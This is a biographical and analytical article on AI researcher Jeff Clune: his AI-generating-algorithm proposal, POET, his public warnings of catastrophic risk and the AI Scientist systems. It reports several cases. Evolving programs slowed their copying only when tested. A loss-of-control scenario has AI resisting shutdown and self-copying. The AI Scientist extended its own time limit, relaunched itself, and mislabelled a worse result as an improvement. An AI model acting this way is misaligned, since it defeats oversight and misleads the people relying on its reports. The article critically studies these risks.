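# Jeff Clune: AI-generating algorithms and warnings of catastrophic AI risk

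## The 2019 proposal and the dangers it named

Jeff Clune is a professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) and a faculty member of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Clune earned two degrees in philosophy, then a doctorate in computer science at Michigan State University in 2010. Much of Clune's early work was in evolutionary computation, which breeds programs, neural networks or simulated robots by copying them with small random changes and keeping the copies that do best. After three years at Cornell, Clune took a post at the University of Wyoming in 2013. From 2015 Clune also helped to lead Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that Uber bought and made the core of Uber AI Labs. Clune left Uber in 2019, led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022, and joined UBC in 2021.

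In May 2019 Clune published a plan for producing human-level AI and, in the same paper, called the plan more dangerous than the usual approach. Between 2022 and 2024 Clune forecast that AI as capable as humans might come soon and signed public warnings of catastrophe. In January 2026 Clune co-founded Recursive, a company that aims to build AI that improves itself. The warnings and the company are in some tension, and both have made Clune a figure in the argument over AI risk.

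### Two routes to general AI

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, uses "general AI" for AI that is roughly as smart as humans or smarter, and declines to define it further. Clune argues that most researchers are pursuing it by a "manual approach" with two phases, but discuss only the first. In Phase One, they look for the parts that intelligence might need. Clune lists nearly sixty candidates, including attention, memory, planning and curiosity, and calls the list "very partial". In Phase Two, they must combine the parts. This is difficult because the possible combinations are endless, a part that works well with some others may fail with the rest, and most parts are black boxes, which makes the combined system very hard to debug. The more ambitious systems of the time combined perhaps six to thirteen parts. Academia also rewards small teams for producing a few papers a year, while Phase Two might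 need something closer to the Apollo programme.

The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which starts simple and learns on its own how to produce general AI. It rests on what Clune calls the Three Pillars. In each, an algorithm learns to do a job that researchers otherwise do by hand.

One job is designing a neural network's architecture, or how its units connect. By 2019, automated search had found architectures that beat human designs on ImageNet, a highly competitive test of image recognition. Another job is designing the learning algorithm, the rule by which a network changes with experience. Ordinary networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, so Clune and colleagues used an outer training process to search for a solution, and got a network to learn 600 tasks in sequence. Both are forms of meta-learning, which uses one learning process to produce a better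 learner. The third job is automatically generating learning environments, the worlds and problems on which the learner trains. Clune considered it the least studied of the three and probably the hardest.

Clune's main evidence that this approach might be faster than building the machine by hand is the history of computer vision. For decades researchers wrote the detectors for edges and textures themselves, and a learning algorithm used what those detectors found. Starting around 2012, networks learned the whole task from data and did it better. Clune expected the same to happen to the machinery of learning itself, helped by the steady growth of computing power, which an AI-GA could use as it became available. Evolution also shows that an algorithm of this kind can work, since Darwinian evolution is a very unintelligent algorithm and it produced the human mind.

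Evolution proves that the route exists, but not how much computation researchers would need to follow it. Clune concedes that nature needed "unfathomable amounts of computation" and bets that researchers can find shortcuts that reduce the amount by several orders of magnitude. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, thought the agenda was natural but doubted the shortcuts, because the complexity of the real world probably mattered a great deal and simulating anything comparable would be very hard.

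To Clune, an AI-GA seemed more likely on balance to produce general AI first, but with "high uncertainty", and elsewhere in the paper Clune described AI-GAs and the manual approach as "roughly equally promising". Clune expected the manual approach to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. If general AI turned out to need only a few simple parts, from which a machine learns the rest, Clune would count that as a point for AI-GAs, so the forecast is rather hard to prove wrong.

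### POET and the walkers

For the environments, Clune favours an open-ended algorithm, a search that keeps producing new and useful things with no fixed end point. It would keep inventing problems and solving them until general AI appeared among the solutions. Clune argues that rewarding a system directly for intelligence wouldn't work, because nobody can define intelligence well enough to score it, and a score would give no guidance for most of the way. Bacteria bred for their IQ test results, for example, would all fail equally. Having a program play a fixed game against copies of itself is also too limited, since no amount of Go will teach it to write poetry. With an open-ended algorithm, nobody would have to define the goal in advance, as Clune trusts that "we will know it when we see it".

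The working example is POET, which Clune and three colleagues at Uber had presented a few months earlier. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) had simulated two-legged walkers cross obstacle courses in a two-dimensional world. A few numbers describe the width of each course's gaps, the height of its stumps and the roughness of its ground. A small neural network steers each walker. The run begins with a single flat course and a walker that can do nothing, and POET then repeats three operations.

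Once a walker scores 200 on its course, which usually means that it can reach the end, POET may make a new course by copying the old one and slightly altering the numbers that define it. POET keeps the new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy, and gives priority to courses unlike those it already has. Each walker trains on its own course. To train it, POET tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the ones that did well. POET also periodically tests walkers on one another's courses. If a walker from another course scores higher than the course's own walker, a copy of it replaces that walker.

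That last operation mattered most. One walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle without standing up, which was good enough there. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy kept stumbling and, over several hundred rounds, learned to stand and jump. POET then moved this walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the shuffling one and eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the old gait after the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched the transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

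They also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps, when success required 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles because they lost 100 points for falling. Training walkers on gradually harder courses often worked at the lowest level of difficulty but fell well short at the higher ones.

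The comparison somewhat favours POET because the test courses are ones it had already invented and solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended systems force this sort of after-the-fact analysis because they have no target set beforehand. POET is also very far from general AI. A run took about ten days on 256 processor cores and produced walkers for a simulated world that could not include objects such as doors or chessboards. The architecture and learning algorithm stayed fixed throughout. The team conceded in *Enhanced POET* (2020) that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Clune and others still hoped that open-endedness like POET's would lead to new kinds of AI (UBC Computer Science, 2021).

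### What Clune thought could go wrong

In a section on safety near the end of the 2019 paper, Clune sets aside the question of whether anyone should build general AI and discusses the additional problems that AI-GAs create.

The largest danger is that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something smarter than people. Researchers could run an almost complete set of ingredients for years with dull results, then add the missing one and set off an open-ended process without using any more computing power. Clune took seriously the science-fiction scene in which a scientist starts an experiment, goes to bed and wakes to find that it has produced sentient life. The first person to succeed might not know until afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen "any time soon" and expected plenty of signs beforehand, but would not rule out an unexpected jump.

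By contrast, Clune wrote, no amount of computing would make a system for recognising images, playing Go or generating text suddenly become sentient. Nothing since has refuted that, but his 2019 proposal hardly treated text generators as a danger, and today's most capable AI systems descend from them.

One commenter on the Alignment Newsletter doubted the jump and expected the large computation to produce gradually better learning algorithms until one of them tried to deceive its makers and failed. People would then notice and either fix the problem or give up on AI-GAs. Another commenter could not think of any existing story of AI turning out safely that an AI-GA would fit.

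Clune also worried about the values of the resulting AI. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, and he thought it harder with AI-generating algorithms because the designer has less control than someone who builds a machine piece by piece. A researcher who copied nature's competition, "red in tooth and claw", might breed an AI given to violence or deception because those traits won in the simulated world. This could happen by accident, or because someone thought competition was the quickest way to general AI and accepted the risk. The worry follows from the design, since a search with no defined goal also doesn't define which values the result should have.

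Clune is more hesitant about opacity. An AI-GA would probably produce a very large black box, whereas people who build a machine by hand understand more of what each part does. But existing networks were already inscrutable, and larger ones might be so inscrutable that the difference would not matter.

The last concern, which Clune expected many readers to dismiss as fantasy, is that simulated agents might suffer. If they can feel, an algorithm modelled on evolution might cause them pain on the way to producing intelligence, as evolution did to animals. Clune asks whether society should ban such algorithms and leaves the question open. Clune wrote that raising these matters was "risky for my career", but argued that if an asteroid had a 1% chance of hitting Earth and ending civilisation in the coming decades, people would be foolish not to discuss it.

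Shah complained that Clune acknowledged these dangers but offered no way to reduce them, which is broadly right. Clune calls for safety research specific to AI-GAs and says AI-GA researchers should stay in constant touch with safety researchers or, better, do safety research themselves, but he proposes no method. He concludes that AI-GA research is "more dangerous" than the manual approach, but that its benefits still outweigh its risks and society should invest substantially more in it.

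### Three reasons for publishing

Clune justifies writing the paper on the grounds that technology on balance does more good than harm, that society is better off knowing about this path and its risks, and that somebody will take the path anyway if it is the fastest. Clune struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after becoming able to. After long discussions, people whose opinions Clune respected disagreed with the decision to publish.

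The argument from technology's generally good record is weak, and Clune immediately withdraws part of it by allowing that this technology "could prove an exception to the rule". A good average is little evidence about a technology whose worst outcome is so much worse than that of any earlier one. The asteroid comparison supports the same conclusion.

Telling people about a danger is easier to defend, because experts who keep it to themselves leave everyone else unprepared. That is a reason to publish a warning, but Clune published it together with a research programme and something of a recruitment pitch, promising few competitors, a manageable literature and less chance of getting scooped. Clune also kept back some ideas about how to reward the generation of interesting environments because the team was still working on them, so selective publication was an option.

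The argument therefore rests mostly on the claim of inevitability, which is historically plausible but imprecise. Human reproductive cloning looks like a counterexample, since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and nobody has credibly reported a cloned person. However, people have much less money and power to gain from human cloning than from general AI.

If the claim is true, somebody will build an AI-GA, and the charge against Clune is about when. Clune says that very few scientists work on AI-GAs and that more resources would "catalyze" progress, which is possible only if the date can change. But by his own reasoning, an earlier date has a drawback, because safety depends most on how well people understand these systems around the time when very powerful ones appear, and learning how such complex artificial brains work "might take many years".

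A more serious difficulty is that Clune expects somebody to take this path if it is the fastest, but is highly uncertain that it is. Clune also thinks the manual approach is safer. On those premises, moving researchers and money from the manual approach to AI-GAs makes it more likely that general AI arrives by the more dangerous route. Saying that general AI is coming regardless does not answer this, because Clune was trying to influence the choice of route. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, later wrote in Time about completely reorienting their own research towards "Scientist AI", a design that would avoid the unchecked agency Bengio regards as the greatest threat.

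Clune does have a defence, which is that a researcher who cannot stop a technology may still affect how it turns out by finding its failures while the systems are weak. He made this argument explicitly in 2026 in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, where he argued that self-improving AI is inevitable, so the best thing to do is to work on making it safe. The argument succeeds only if his work does more for safety than it does to hasten self-improving AI, and in 2019 it had not done much for safety.

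### Control against creativity

The first substantial discussion of safety came a year later, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that open-ended search has its own safety problem, a tension between creativity and control. In ordinary machine learning, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy, but in open-ended search the designer sets the rules under which a whole population innovates, without knowing what will emerge. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to regulating an economy. The rules may not reward what the designer wants, and the resulting agents may come to want something other than what the rules reward, just as evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who enjoy sex and use birth control.

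Ecoffet and colleagues see possible good in that second gap, which is unusual for a safety paper. They suggest that nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans having gone beyond what evolution rewarded, and that it may even be desirable for artificial agents to do the same. The idea is attractive when humans are the ones going beyond evolution's rewards, but in an AI-GA the designers take evolution's place, and the agents would be going beyond what the designers rewarded.

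A story from digital evolution, Clune's old field, shows that even very simple evolving programs can be hard to control. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them. One came from Charles Ofria, who supervised Clune's postdoctoral work at Michigan State. To study how self-copying programs cope with harmful mutations, Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

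Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria changed the inputs to match normal conditions. The programs then evolved to perform their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test and sped up afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent as the programs ran and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

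These programs had no intentions and no notion of a test, yet selection alone got them past the safeguard twice. That should temper the hope that an early AI-GA will give warning by trying to deceive its makers and failing. Ofria noticed only because copying speed outside the test was easy to measure, and there is no comparably simple measure of a general AI's values.

Ecoffet and colleagues turn these worries into research questions. One is whether the products of open-ended search can be predicted at all. They propose running a search for a while, splitting it into several copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge. If small random differences lead to very different results, a safe outcome in one run is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Another question is whether a search can find what its designers want without ever trying something catastrophic.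 In a simple benchmark, the search would have to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that makes the robot hit a wall. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, and say the existing evidence does not settle whether anyone can productively resolve the tension between creativity and control.

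## Forecast and public warnings, 2022 to 2025

In 2019 Clune thought it unlikely that anyone would set off a runaway AI-GA "any time soon". On 23 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he estimated a 30% chance that general AI would arrive by 2030.

The occasion was the AGI Debate, an online event that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, ran with the Canadian organisation Montreal.AI (Stevenson 2023, *City academic participates in the Montreal.AI debate*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for general AI. Clune called his talk "AI-generating algorithms: the fastest path to AGI". The title is bolder than his 2019 paper, in which he at one point described AI-GAs and the manual approach as "roughly equally promising".

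Clune counted a system as general AI if it was "capable of doing more than 50% of economically valuable human work", according to a ZDNET report quoted by the blog New Savanna (2022). He thought researchers could build such a system without a new paradigm. He ended by saying "We are not ready" and calling for people to start planning.

### The fourth pillar

Much of the new confidence came from human data. Clune now added a fourth pillar to the Three Pillars, which was to train the system first on what people have already written, drawn or done. His example was a project in which his team at OpenAI taught a neural network to play the video game Minecraft.

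The team wanted the network to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled human over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. A program that presses keys at random will practically never make one, so ordinary trial-and-error learning has no successes to learn from. YouTube has years of footage of people playing the game, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. Clune explained the team's solution in March 2023 on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. The team paid people to play for a modest number of hours and recorded their actions. They trained one network on these recordings to infer each action from the seconds of video before and after it. This is fairly easy, since when a character jumps, the player has probably just pressed the jump button. The team then used this network to label every action in about eight years of YouTube video.

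A second network, which was given only past frames, learned from the labelled video to predict the next action, much as GPT learns to predict the next word. This training alone enabled it to make simple tools. After further training by trial and error, it learned to make the pickaxe. Clune doubted that even a computer the size of a planet could have learned to do this without the videos.

Human data is one of the shortcuts that the 2019 plan needed but lacked. Clune told TalkRL that putting something like GPT inside an AI-GA might bring success "maybe even decades" sooner. He didn't think human data alone would be enough. Nobody knows a cure for cancer, so an AI that finds one will have to run experiments and learn from them, and Clune still wanted generated environments and better learning algorithms for that purpose. Trying out thousands of architectures at the size of GPT would also cost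 far too much. Clune expected AI to test designs at small scale and then scale up the promising ones, as human researchers do. This idea is close to his later system, The AI Scientist.

The fourth pillar is a significant revision, because in 2019 Clune had hardly treated text generators as a danger, and by 2023 he wanted a text generator at the core of the dangerous programme.

### The argument over scaling

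After several speakers at the debate had listed the failings of large language models, Clune bluntly asked them why anyone should stop scaling now and add more structure by hand. He said ChatGPT had fewer of these flaws than GPT-3, which had fewer than GPT-2, and that each improvement had come from using the same approach at a larger scale.

Dileep George, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, denied that the flaws were getting fewer. He granted that the systems were improving, but said that many algorithms improve with scale and that what matters is how efficiently they do it. Earlier in the evening he had argued that an inferior technology can keep getting bigger and more impressive for quite a while, citing the Hindenburg, an airship that burned in 1937, long after aeroplanes had crossed the Atlantic.

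Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in AI, disputed the history, saying that ChatGPT was no larger than the biggest GPT-3 and had improved through a great deal of human feedback, for which OpenAI was rumoured to have paid over $10 million. She also expected the rare cases in which these systems fail to be "a much bigger monster than we expect". Marcus warned against settling on an answer too early.

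Choi was right that size alone didn't explain ChatGPT, which also relied on human feedback. But that feedback is human data, so her correction supports the fourth pillar. In *An epic AI Debate*, Marcus (2022) described Clune and the deep learning pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber as the two speakers notably more hopeful about current techniques, and recalled that "sparks flew" when they said so.

### Scoring a 30% forecast

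Marcus answered the forecast with "I'll take your bet". At Clune's odds, Clune would have put up $30 against Marcus's $70. Marcus doesn't mention a bet in his account of the evening, and the offer may have gone no further than that remark. Two years later, he agreed to a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on far more specific terms. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) lists tasks such as writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

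The Brier penalty, a standard way to score a forecast, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Clune's 30% forecast will get a penalty of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if general AI arrives by the deadline and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. A sceptic who had said 5% would get about 0.90 if it arrives by then and 0.0025 if it doesn't.

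If general AI does not arrive by the forecast's deadline, the sceptic will score better, but that would be weak evidence of better judgement. Clune's forecast gives this outcome a 70% chance and the sceptic's gives it 95%, so it would favour the sceptic by only about 1.4 to 1. If general AI does arrive by then, the result would favour Clune by 6 to 1. Neither outcome could show that 30% was the right number rather than 20% or 50%.

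Clune's forecast was much earlier than those of most of his colleagues. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance only around 2060. But that forecast was for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much harder test than doing half of valuable work, so the difference in questions explains some of the gap.

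Clune also changed his test. At the debate, AI had to be capable of the work, but three months later, on TalkRL, it had to be "doing 50% of the work that got paid for in 2023". AI might be able to do half of all paid work years before employers let it. Neither version excludes physical work such as nursing, building or cooking, so an AI that could do most office jobs might still fail the test. In the same interview, Clune said he would stick with 30%, though he was perhaps "a little bit more aggressive now". He also thought the world would "probably" meet that definition by about 2030, although "probably" normally means a chance above 30%.

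### What Clune said he feared

In a second talk at the debate, Clune argued against programming explicit values into machines because nobody knows how to write ethics as code, and because learned systems will outperform hand-coded ones by so much that society will adopt them anyway. He preferred to train AI on human feedback, with a never-ending supply of examples, debates and awkward cases. He thought the gravest danger was general AI in the hands of unscrupulous people, especially as large language models became easier to train.

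The emphasis was different in 2019, when the largest danger was a well-meaning scientist losing control of a process. The newer worry is also more ordinary, and better alignment does little to relieve it, since a criminal would want an AI that faithfully does what its owner wants.

In his closing advice at the debate, Clune told people outside AI to work on governance questions, such as who decides what happens once general AI exists and how to get everyone on the planet to agree. But he also tried to recruit AI researchers to work on learned methods, arguing that the general AI "that we're creating" was most likely to incorporate those.

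By March 2023 Clune was somewhat more cautious. On TalkRL he said society needed to think deeply about "whether we should do this", a question he had set aside in his 2019 paper, and about how fast and how safely to do it. He also wanted everyone in the field to take something like the doctor's Hippocratic oath to do no harm.

Clune gave a numerical forecast for general AI but not for catastrophe, either in that interview or in his 2026 essay on self-improving AI. The closest he came was the asteroid analogy in the 2019 paper. He also did not describe a change of heart. In the essay, he wrote that he had thought about the risks for over a decade and had "literally lost sleep many nights" over them. The 2019 paper supports this retrospective account.

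Clune had come to think general AI was nearer. He told TalkRL that a few years earlier nobody really had to define it, because building it was so hard, but systems were now good enough that the date of its arrival depended on the definition. He gave GPT-4 a fairly good chance of passing a well-run Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and thought GPT-5 probably would. He had earlier discussed the danger of AI in a section near the end of a paper, and he now signed public statements because of it.

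### The extinction statement

The first of these, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence of 22 words, its signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center, a non-profit in San Francisco, confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

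Clune is on the list as an AI scientist at UBC and the Vector Institute. By then he was also a senior research adviser to DeepMind, but the list does not include that role.

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, objected that the signatories had given no tangible scenario for extinction. In *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, he went through the eight kinds of risk on the Center's website and found only one, the use of AI in weapons, that might plausibly kill everyone. Even in that category, the main example was chemical weapons, which are already illegal. He argued that extinction is a very specific event and that those who predict it have to explain how it would happen.

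The organisers had kept the statement short on purpose. Roose reported that they wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular risks or remedies. The Center also hoped to make it widely known that many serious people were worried. A short statement suited those limited aims, since a longer one would have lost signatures, and before May 2023 a researcher worried about extinction could easily feel alone. But the statement did not explain how the danger works, and Cristianini was right to ask for an explanation.

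Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) doubted that the signatories were warning about the right danger. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control technology. Clune had made a similar point about unscrupulous actors, but Lazar and colleagues were also wary of the powerful technologists behind the statement.

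A signature on a text this short is weak evidence of the signer's views. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he expected to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived, and that he should learn not to sign group statements. Clune's signature is stronger evidence because he had already published an account of how a dangerous AI might arise.

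### How control might be lost

Clune and 24 co-authors published a fuller answer to Cristianini in the journal Science in May 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes how people might lose control of AI.

The scenario begins with companies that have strong commercial reasons to build AI that pursues goals and acts without supervision. Some of these systems end up with undesirable goals. A malicious person may put them there, but an honest developer can also do so by accident, because the reward used in training rarely captures everything the developer intends and training never covers every situation the system will meet. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had described much the same gap between rewards and goals in open-ended search.

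An AI with the wrong goals has reason to avoid being stopped. It might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, or copy itself across servers around the world as computer worms do. AI already writes much of the world's software, so a later system could leave security holes in that software and use them to break into bank and military systems or take control of communications. In open conflict, it might use weapons, including biological ones.

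People could also lose control of AI without any plotting on its part. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than people, companies and armies that insist on human checks will lose to those that don't, and everyone will gradually hand decisions over to AI. This is the more persuasive half of the argument because it doesn't depend on the AI's goals.

Bengio and colleagues give no probabilities, and they qualify most of the steps with "may" or "could". They explain the early steps best and say very little about the last one, from lost control to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", which is the step Cristianini had asked about. Still, readers can now say which step they doubt, which the 22-word statement didn't allow.

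### What the Science paper demanded

Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. They called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, including problems such as understanding what happens inside a model and telling whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well outside it. Ofria's self-copying programs, which slowed down only when tested, are a primitive example of the second problem.

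Tests can show that a model is dangerous but can't reliably show that it is safe, because a slightly different setting may bring out an ability the testers missed. The paper therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the system's risks stay within acceptable limits, supported by evidence and falsifiable claims. Aviation and medical device companies already make safety cases. Governments would set the limits, have experts check the argument, and hold the developer liable if it turned out to be wrong.

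A developer can easily make a safety case for a weak system by showing that it isn't able to do much harm. For a very capable system, the developer would have to show that it won't use its abilities to cause harm, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody yet has the methods for this. If regulators applied the rule strictly, it would stop the most advanced development until somebody invented those methods.

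The paper asks governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict what they may do on their own, and halt development and deployment when worrying abilities appear, until adequate protections exist. It says companies should publish if-then commitments until such laws are in place. A company might promise, for instance, that if a model proves able to copy itself onto outside servers, training will stop until the company's security can prevent that. Because a company can release itself from its own promise, the paper calls for outsiders to scrutinise the commitments and for regulators to turn the best ones into rules for everyone.

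The main demand of 2024 had already appeared in an October 2023 preprint signed by 24 people, including Clune. BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* reported that the preprint made the same call for a third of research spending. The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* reported that the preprint also warned of losing control over autonomous systems.

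The Science paper doesn't discuss open-ended search or the danger Clune described in 2019, that an AI-GA could run away once somebody adds the last ingredient. It calls for the most urgent scrutiny to go to the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and for small, predictable models and low-risk academic research to be spared red tape. That is sensible for large language models, but it would help less against such an accident, because people couldn't foresee it from the size of the computer.

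Clune may have stopped believing in that accident, or the worry may have been too unusual for a consensus paper. There is no way to tell, because the paper has 25 authors and no sentence in it can be attributed to him specifically. When he cited it in 2026, he described it as a call "to prioritize AI safety and be aware of the risks", which is much milder than a call for governments to be able to halt development.

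The paper's acknowledgements disclose that Clune was advising Google DeepMind, a post he held from 2023 to 2025 according to his CV. The paper's demands would have placed a heavy burden on DeepMind, so the connection is no reason to think he signed to please the company. However, large companies can afford regulation better than small ones, and readers were entitled to know about his role.

In an interview around the start of 2025, Clune himself favoured coalitions of democracies and regulation of the most advanced models. He wrote in 2026 that he had advised officials or committees of the American, Canadian and European governments on AI risk.

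In April 2025, Clune took part in a conference in Singapore (SCAI, *Jeff Clune*, 2025) that led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. The list covers how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks, and monitor and control them in use. It emphasizes work that rival companies and countries would have reason to share. This was easier to agree on than the *Science* paper because a research agenda doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI.

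Later that year Clune became a scientific adviser to LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI. LawZero's page *Jeff Clune* also lists his post at DeepMind, so for a time he advised both.

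## Building systems that do AI research, 2023 to 2026

While Clune was warning of catastrophic AI risk, he and his collaborators were building systems that automate AI research. The best known write machine learning papers, design AI agents or rewrite their own code. This work continues his 2019 programme using large language models, which he had mostly left out of it.

POET could alter only a few numbers, so it produced only obstacle courses. A language model can alter a program, which can describe a learning algorithm, an agent or a simulated world. Because it is trained on a great deal of human writing, it can also roughly guess which new things people would find interesting, which open-ended search had always struggled to do. In OMNI-EPIC (2025), Clune and colleagues used both abilities to generate learning environments as code. Clune had considered generating environments the hardest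 of the Three Pillars.

### The AI Scientist

In *The AI Scientist* (2024), Lu, Lu and colleagues presented a system that carries out machine learning research from idea to finished paper. Clune supervised the work with Jakob Foerster of Oxford and David Ha of Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo.

A run starts from a template, a short program that performs a small experiment, such as training a tiny language model on Shakespeare. A large language model proposes ways to change the template. For each idea, the model writes a plan for experiments and rates the idea's interest, novelty and feasibility. The system saves each idea in an archive, which the model uses when proposing the next one. It also searches a database of scientific papers and drops ideas that are too similar to published work.

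A coding assistant called Aider then edits the template to carry out the plan. If the program crashes or runs too long, Aider receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. After each experiment it writes notes on the results and can revise the plan, for up to five rounds. It makes plots, fills in a blank conference paper section by section from the notes, and looks for earlier work to cite.

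Finally, another language model reviews the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The reviews are supposed to inform the next round of ideas, so that the system builds on its own discoveries. In the reported runs, however, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for reviews because that was faster. The runs showed that the system could write papers, but hardly tested whether it could keep building on its earlier work.

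Each paper cost about $10 to $15 to produce. The automated reviewer scored papers on the NeurIPS scale, where the average accepted paper gets about 6. Papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models the team tried, averaged between 3.4 and 4.1 in each of three research areas, and the highest score was 6.

One of the papers described a result that was 3.3% worse as a 3.3% "improvement". It also named the wrong computer hardware, because the system had no access to that information. The system sometimes implemented its ideas incorrectly, had trouble identifying the larger of two numbers, and rarely invented whole results. Lu and colleagues compared it to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it works. They advised readers to treat the papers as hints and not to take the science at face value.

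Lu and colleagues had also run the system with very little sandboxing, meaning barriers between a program and the rest of the computer. One experiment relaunched itself over and over until a person stepped in. Another filled nearly a terabyte with saved copies of its progress. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend it. Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing and restricted internet access for future runs. They warned that a similar system with access to a robotic biology laboratory might create a dangerous virus before anyone could intervene, and said the field needed to work immediately on aligning such systems.

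### One paper in three

The second version, described by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) in *The AI Scientist-v2*, needs no template and replaces the single line of experiments with a tree search. The system writes several versions of an experiment at once and runs them all. It then tries to repair some of those that fail and improves the most promising of the rest. It works in four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning it, running the main experiments, and removing parts to see which ones matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best version to carry forward. A model that can read images checks the plots.

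To test the results on human judges, the team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low. As arranged beforehand, the team withdrew the successful paper because researchers had not yet agreed on rules for publishing work by AI.

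People chose which papers to submit but did not edit them. The team picked three of about forty ideas the system produced, ran each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

Even that was a fairly low standard. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so if each of three ordinary papers had a 70% chance, at least one would get in about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The system had one paper accepted out of three, which is below the average for human submissions, even though people had picked its best candidates. The result is still remarkable, because less than a year earlier the system's predecessor had trouble comparing two numbers.

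The accepted paper tested a method for helping neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and found that it didn't work. This suited a workshop devoted to disappointing results. When the team examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could seriously undermine the results. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions this overlap, which also shows how much a reviewer can miss by reading only the paper.

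Yamada and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of the first version by Beel, Kan and Baumgart, whose title asks whether the system was "wishful thinking or an emerging reality". The workshop reviewers were more positive, but wanted a better explanation of why the method should work and tests on more than one kind of network. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for a main conference. They mostly responded to doubts about quality by saying that better models would fix the faults.

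Lu, Lu and colleagues tried to support that reply with data in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in Nature in March 2026. The paper covers both versions of the system and the workshop test, and adds measurements of how quality changes with the language model and the amount of computation. The system's papers scored higher when it used newer models or could run more experiments. A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

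These scores come from an automated reviewer, so the trend is only as reliable as the reviewer's assessments. On ICLR submissions from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Human reviewers also scored 66% when two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers in 2021. However, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the comparable human figure was 17%. Because it is lenient and reads the manuscript but not the code, some of the improvement could come from newer models writing more convincing papers.

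The Point's *AI scientists are changing research* (2026) called the AI-written paper's finding "unusually underwhelming" and said the noteworthy part was how the system had produced it. That seems fair. In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune said that more research could turn the system into communities of AI scientists that endlessly build on their own discoveries. This is close to the open-ended process he had proposed in 2019.

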